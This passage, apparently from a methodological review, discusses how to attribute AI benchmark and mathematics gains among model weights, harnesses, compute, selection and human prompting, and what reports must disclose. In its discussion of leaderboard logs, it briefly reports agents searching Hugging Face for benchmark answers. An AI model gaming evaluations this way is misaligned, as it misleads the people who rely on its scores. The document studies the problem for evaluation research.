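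The choice of period matters even more. METR's original doubling time was 7 months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In two years, a 2-hour horizon would grow to about 20 hours at the slower rate and about 200 hours at the faster one.

Faster growth could come from spending more on each task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* includes a simple check that compares the doubling time of inference costs with that of the horizon. If costs double faster, each hour of human work that an agent can replace is getting more expensive, and budgets will eventually limit the trend. As the title indicates, such unsustainable spending probably doesn't explain most recent progress.

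Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. That explanation combines two causes, because reasoning models are trained in a new way and also use more inference compute.

A break in the frontier trend may also come from one company's models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's models improved faster. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. If both speed-ups came from the same one-time change, the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a forecaster would be wrong to expect the growth rate to keep doubling. This explanation is plausible, though the data for each company are sparse.

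### A measure that needs no harness

Pretraining loss avoids the harness problem because the model doesn't do a task. It reads a fixed text and predicts each next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". With N tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_N for the correct ones, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is

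L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower is better. The expression e^(−L) converts a loss back into a typical probability for the correct token.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on a fixed set of its own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures, to which the last column adds the typical probabilities:

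| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Tools, retries and selection among answers don't affect this number, and OpenAI reports that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower it either. Loss therefore excludes the effects of the harness and most variation in inference compute, but it still reflects the engineering that goes into training. As Raschka notes, developers decide how much code to include in the training data, and more code would presumably lower the loss on OpenAI's test without a similar gain elsewhere.

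METR analysts Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

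Broad capability measures moved quite differently:

| Period | OpenAI's loss | Capability indexes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Nearly flat | Rose, and sped up from 2024 |
| From early 2026 | Fell about seven times as fast | No matching break |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. One pair of models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) supports his conclusion. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed this gain, much of which Lorica credits to reinforcement learning.

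Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies use different test texts, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

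The lack of a matching break in 2026 is harder to explain. METR offers a possible explanation in a note that has had less review than its main research. It suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and raw prediction has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Benchmarks that don't limit output length reward both.

The sudden fall in loss might also reflect accumulated research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefits of two years of research together. If so, the recent slope would be a poor guide to the next few years. Mowshowitz mentions two possible measurement problems, the small amount of test data and a change of tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the same text into fewer,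 longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. If the loss figures weren't corrected for this, the change could hide some progress between those two models, but it wouldn't explain a break in 2026.

The forecast depends heavily on which slope is used. Starting from a loss of 0.76, reaching OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about five or six months at the recent rate and about three years at the earlier one. Even if the date were correct, we would not know which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

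A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can be lower for a less accurate model. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 51% both times, so it gets both right, with an average loss of 0.67. Model B gives 99% and 45%, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.40. Loss is best used to check the pretraining part of a trend, alongside task scores from a fixed harness.

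### Whether harness gains will last

Models may learn to do most of what harnesses now do for them, and results on SWE-bench Verified give this some support. Better elicitation added 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in Liu and Han's tests of 2026 models, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-swe-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average. Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, and the comparisons used different harnesses. METR's result also supports this, since a plain loop was enough for Opus 4.5. If this continues on new tasks, scores in simple harnesses will rise faster than scores in the best ones until the two are equal. A forecast that extends the past trend in simple harnesses would then predict too late a date for cheap, lightly engineered agents to become capable.

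Gundlach and colleagues think harnesses will probably stay important or become more so, but they allow that there may be little room for better designs, in which case gains would stop once everyone had adopted the best ones. Their data cover too short a period to show which will happen. However, harness gaps reappear on new kinds of task, such as the 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A trend in harness gains measured across a series of new benchmarks could therefore continue even if the gap on each benchmark closed within a year or two.

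Automating harness design would make the two slopes harder to separate. Models can already improve a strong harness, but so far only slightly. If they get much better at this, each new model will bring harness improvements that people didn't have to design, and the harness slope will partly depend on the model slope. Gundlach and colleagues also expect companies to spend more inference compute on optimising harnesses, and to train models and harnesses together. Adding separate forecasts for models and harnesses would then miss the interaction between them.

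A forecaster could tell these futures apart by plotting two lines at the same cost per task, one for a fixed simple harness and one for the best harness available at each date. Pimpale and colleagues came close in 2025, but their upper line mixed the two kinds of data. The forecaster would need to score every model on both lines and add new tasks as scores on the old ones approach the ceiling.

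## What a report must show before learning gets the credit

A forecaster can plot those two lines only if each published score comes with its harness and its cost. Many scores don't, and a report that gives both may still claim more than its evidence supports. Claims about AI results come in three strengths:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "This system reached the score" | Model version and settings, full harness, cost, number of attempts, how someone chose among them, and human help |
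| "The model improved" | Old and new models in the same harnesses, with equal budgets and the best known prompt for each |
| "Learning produced the gain" | A well-tuned substitute for the learned part, an ablation with its uncertainty, and problems written after training ended |

The weakest claim is about what one system did on one occasion, which is all a buyer needs to know if the company sells that exact system. The report must still describe fully how the result was obtained, because a published proof doesn't show whether the system found it on the first attempt or the thousandth. The description should also cover human help, including work done before the run, such as rewording the problem. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests on the uncertainty inequality, rewording the problem mattered far more than the search method.

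A claim that a model improved compares two models, so both need to be tested under the same conditions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, which is almost twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models. Two harnesses are a sensible minimum, since one may happen to suit the new model. If the new model leads in only one of them, the report should name that harness when it claims an improvement.

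To credit a gain to learning, a report must rule out the possibilities that a simpler method does as well, that the learned part adds little to the system, and that the model memorized the answers. A claim about one training method also needs a control run without that method, as the random-reward experiments showed.

### A score with no model in it

A report can document a system perfectly and still give no information about the system's model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The benchmark has an agent download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and retry failed requests. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

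The harness handled retries, page-turning and the removal of duplicates. The grader checked the format of the answer but never compared the records with the true ones, so a set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the model and graded its records against the truth. Eight models then scored from 0.974, for Claude Fable 5, down to zero, for two open models. Both changes were necessary, because every model still tied when the better grader was used with the old harness.

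The two open models probably handled faults better than their zeros suggest, because the new set-up also made models write out the whole cleaned list, and a weak model can fail at that alone. But the tie in the original scores is hard to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues propose that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model made the decisions the benchmark is supposed to test. Otherwise, the developer should either let the model make those decisions or call the result system-level performance, which is only the first claim.

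### What existing proposals ask for

The most detailed proposal is the Harness Card in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Every benchmark submission would come with a form covering seven layers:

| Layer | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Time limits, maximum steps, network access |
| Tools | List of tools, format of error messages |
| Context | Size limit, how the harness shortens or retrieves history |
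| Scheduling | Stopping rule, retries, delegation |
| Observability | Which logs and traces the run leaves behind |
| Verification | Self-checks, test runs, validation of the final answer |
| Governance | Permissions, points where a person must approve |

The card covers much of the first claim, but it has no field for dollars spent, the number of complete runs, or the work people did before the run. A developer could fill in every line without mentioning that the published result was the best of fifty runs. For the second claim, developers would, under the proposal, test at least two models in two harnesses, keeping the task order, environment, grading script and stopping rules the same. They would also count how often the ranking of two models reverses between harnesses.

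The accompanying experiment ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. A different model came first in every harness:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The paper reports a harness variance 7.8 times the model variance and calls the harness the "binding constraint" on such tasks. That phrase is too strong for this evidence. The researchers picked the three models because a public ranking had them almost level, and the minimal harness had no retries or summaries of earlier steps. Both choices make a large ratio more likely. A lead of half a point on 100 tasks could easily reverse on a different 100. The experiment is still a good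 argument for disclosure, because companies advertise leads of this size.

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* (ICLR 2026) divides an agent's performance among the model, the scaffold and the "world", meaning the workspace and the knowledge available to the agent. Including the world is useful because an agent with web access can do better this year than last year, with the same weights and harness, because somebody has since posted the answer. The paper's reporting template has four headings, Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. Budget and Trace are better than the Harness Card for reporting how much effort went into a single success.

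Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that earlier work had tested four or more of their chosen models in the same harness on only two of nine agent benchmarks. Published scores therefore didn't allow a proper comparison of the models on the other seven. They ran the comparisons themselves, testing nine models in shared harnesses over 21,730 runs and recording the cost of each.

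Kapoor and colleagues also kept the logs, which mattered as much as the scores because they revealed two problems that would not have appeared on a form describing the configuration. In some runs, the agent had searched Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for the benchmark's answers. One harness for a customer-service benchmark also contained leaked test data, so the researchers removed that harness from their analysis.

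ARC Prize publishes two labelled scores, one from its Standard harness and one from a maker's adapter. This approach is the least demanding of the four, and it supports the second claim as long as readers compare scores with the same label. The Harness Card, the leaderboard and ARC Prize's labels do not cover the third claim, because none of them requires a run with the learned part replaced.

### Claims about open mathematical problems

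A proof of an open problem is a single success rather than a score, so readers have no failure rate to help them judge how the system works. They also can't tell where a proof came from just because it is correct. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, found that the solutions were already in the literature, as Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* recounts. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but the people who had published the proofs deserved the credit for them.

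*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* applied its template to public reports that AI had solved open problems and found that they left out information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings. The paper focuses on two steps, breaking a problem into smaller goals and translating it into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check each step. Both steps help a great deal and depend on the tools and outside information available to the system.

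OpenAI's releases have varied in what they disclose. Its account of an earlier set of proofs, submitted to the First Proof challenge, is a good example of what the first claim requires because it describes the human help frankly. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts.

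In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company stressed that the model was general-purpose and that nobody had tailored it to search through proof strategies. OpenAI also measured how often the model succeeded with different amounts of inference compute, which is much more informative than a single success. The company said that ten proofs released in August cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) welcomed this figure but pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems used up $2,000 without being solved, and had not included the prompts. The release included an account of how each proof came together, but a language model had reconstructed it afterwards from unpublished records.

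### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture is about puzzles with many unknowns and rules that each link two of them. Once you fix one unknown, a rule allows exactly one value for the other, as in x − y = 3 on a clock with seven hours. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) to tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, as a result, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation technique is NP-hard for a whole range of optimisation problems.

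The proof comes with a Lean certificate, as Aaronson notes, so a computer has checked each step, and the three claims concern only what produced it. OpenAI's disclosures mostly describe the release as a whole:

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed | Enough for the first claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An unnamed internal model | No, since nobody else can identify or run it |
| Prompt | Prompts for ten of the 372 results | Only for those ten |
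| Sampling | Most results came from one prompt to one agent | Not for an individual result |
| Compute | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average | Not for an individual result |
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 | Yes, for the release |
| Tools during the work | Not in the announcement | No |
| Checking | A Lean certificate for this proof | Yes for correctness, no for how anyone selected it |
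| Human direction | Little beyond the prompts | No |

The sampling entry comes from *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), and the number of attempted problems comes from *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The average compute comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release in detail and counted the prompts in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The same ten results come with summaries of the model's attempts, which Leech and colleagues object to calling "reasoning traces".

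The most useful number in the release is the 4,000 problems attempted. Willison had complained in August about the lack of such a number. The 372 problems are about 9% of those attempted. Leech and colleagues put the fully solved ones at 63% of the 372, or roughly 234, which is about 6% of all attempts. The three-hour average covers results, so it probably excludes the failures. If every failed problem also took three hours, the release used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. Leech and colleagues' very rough price of $100 to $1,000 per result would then become about $1,100 to $11,000. That is eleven times the figure a reader would take from the announcement, though still very cheap for results of this importance.

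**Sampling.** One agent, one prompt and three hours would leave very little room for an elaborate harness. Leech and colleagues note that this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used before. If the Unique Games proof was produced this way, the weights deserve much more of the credit than the software around them. But the three-hour figure is an average, and an average is least reliable for the most extreme cases. OpenAI said that another headline result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours of compute. The Unique Games proof is at least as likely to have received extra effort as a typical result on the list.

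About 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI plans to add more as it obtains them. For most of the results, then, Lean can't have been the filter that decided which of the 4,000 attempts to release. A model or mathematicians may have made that choice instead, and the inventory should include this selector. As with pass@k, a system can fail on many attempts and still succeed if it can recognise a correct proof, so the selector shares the credit.

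**Human direction.** People posed the conjecture, stated it precisely and chose to put it on the list. This counts as human preparation, but any mathematician working on a famous conjecture would start with the same. The important unknown is how the prompt was worded. A prompt that only states the problem and asks for a proof leaves the ideas to the model, but suggesting a type of code to try would move some of the credit to the prompt's writer.

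The release doesn't show that the model improved, because it doesn't compare it with an earlier one. OpenAI would need to give an earlier model the same prompts and the same three hours, and draw the test problems from all 4,000 attempts. Testing only on the 372 successes would make even an equally good older model look worse, because those problems were selected for the new model having solved them. The new model's 9% success rate is lower than the 45% that Leech and colleagues mention from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but this doesn't show that the model got worse, because the new list may well have been much harder.

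The evidence for the third claim is better, even though OpenAI ran none of the tests. No hand-written prover could plausibly take on a problem like this, so a formal substitution test would show almost nothing. The problem was also open, which makes it as fresh as a test can be. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, gave Aaronson her first impressions of a completely new and bizarre code with a recursive construction, different from the two codes that researchers in the field would have expected. Her description is strong evidence that the model had not just found other people's answers, as it had in October 2025.

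Moshkovitz also complained that the paper invokes much previous work without explaining why it applies. The model clearly drew on decades of human research. Human researchers were making progress too, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. The model still deserves credit for its proof, since learning from the literature is learning, and mathematicians do it as well.

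Learning was very probably necessary for this proof and probably deserves most of the credit. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how to divide the rest among inference compute, selection and the prompt, or whether an older model with the same help would have produced it. One line in the repository for each result would settle much of this if it listed the number of runs, the hours, the tools, the prompt and the person or program that picked the answer.

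### What safety evaluations need instead

A safety evaluation that tests whether a model could help with a cyberattack should measure the most the model could do for a capable and determined user. The tester should therefore use the best prompts, tools and harness available, allow plenty of attempts, and perhaps train the model further. A fair comparison in a plain harness, which holds elicitation constant to attribute gains, is of little use for this purpose.

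The two can differ widely. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, when it could use Python. Epoch AI measured 11% in its own harness. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's possible explanations: a stronger harness at OpenAI, more inference compute, or a different set of problems. Readers should use the 11% to compare o3-mini with other models Epoch AI tested, but if they are worried about what o3-mini could do, they should start from the 32% and treat it as a lower bound, because a better harness might raise the score.

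European policy reflects the second view. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, includes a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate those models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include further training and changes to the harness, tools and inference compute. The elicitation should match what the relevant attackers could manage and how people will use the model, with equivalent harnesses and tools. This makes sense for safety, but the harness can then change with every new model, so two scores that both comply with the code may be useless for deciding whether the model improved.

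Government testers face the same choice, and Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, supports either option. It keeps the test questions, the "solver" (roughly, the harness) and the scorer separate, so a tester can use a stronger solver for a safety evaluation and a fixed one for a comparison.

METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is good enough when, given a reasonable budget, more spending hardly changes it, but that a measure has to account for spending when more of it raises the score a lot. In a safety evaluation, a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a warning, because an attacker with more money would get further. For an attribution claim, it means that a gain might disappear once the older model gets the larger budget too.

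### The cheapest adequate tests

Cost is a weak reason for developers to object to disclosure. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) fits the essentials into one table. Its main agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 with high reasoning effort and a limit of $7, 150 steps and 60 minutes per run. The models that refereed their work had $3.50 and 60 steps each, and any agent that used 85% of a budget was asked to finish. The paper also names the hosting service, Amazon Bedrock, a detail that is easy to overlook. In Epoch AI's tests, Bedrock failed to pass on the reasoning-effort setting for GPT-OSS.

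Comparisons add expense, but often less than people expect. The whole grid of three models and three harnesses in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cost $215.79. About $91 of that went to running GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in the minimal and full harnesses, which is enough to meet the paper's proposed minimum of two models and two harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of about $1.84 per run. But a single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000. For tests that expensive, a developer can run a random sample of the tasks, as long as the report doesn't claim more precision than the sample allows. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks have only an even chance of revealing a 13-point difference, so a small test can support a claim that a new model is far better, but not that it is 3 points better.

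Running a substitute in place of the model is often the cheapest test. Zhang and colleagues needed only a script with no model to discover that their benchmark couldn't distinguish between models. Benchmark builders can write such a script before spending money on any model. Testing on new problems can also be cheap if the benchmark generates them. ComtradeBench generates its records from a random seed, so a new seed gives new data and the correct answers, although a model could still have learned the general pattern of the tasks.

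Secrecy is a more serious objection, since a good harness can be worth a lot to a company, but the company can support the second claim without publishing its harness. It can run both models in its private harness and in a public one such as mini-swe-agent, and publish all four labelled scores. If the gain is about the same in both, the private harness hardly matters to the claim. A company that wants to keep its prompts for open mathematical problems secret could at least state their length, whether they contained hints and whether the wording was the same for every problem, or show them to an outside mathematician who reports on them.

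A company that discloses its harness can still try ten and publish only the one that makes its new model look best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists this as an open problem. One remedy that takes little extra effort is to choose the harness in advance on a separate set of tasks, as METR does.

Outsiders testing closed models depend on what the company offers. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that services that pass requests to several hosts may serve a compressed version by default. An old score may therefore describe a model that no longer exists. A report should give the exact version, the provider and the date. The best time to run the old and new models side by side is the week the new one launches, while both are usually still available.

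Only OpenAI can run some tests, such as retraining Astra without retained reasoning or repeating its reinforcement learning with random rewards. The cheapest adequate option is to run them on a small model from the same family, trained with the same method, and publish the results alongside the claim. A small model may not behave like a large one, so this would be only weak evidence about the frontier model. A company that doesn't want to run those tests can make the second claim, that its model improved, and leave open which part of the training was responsible.
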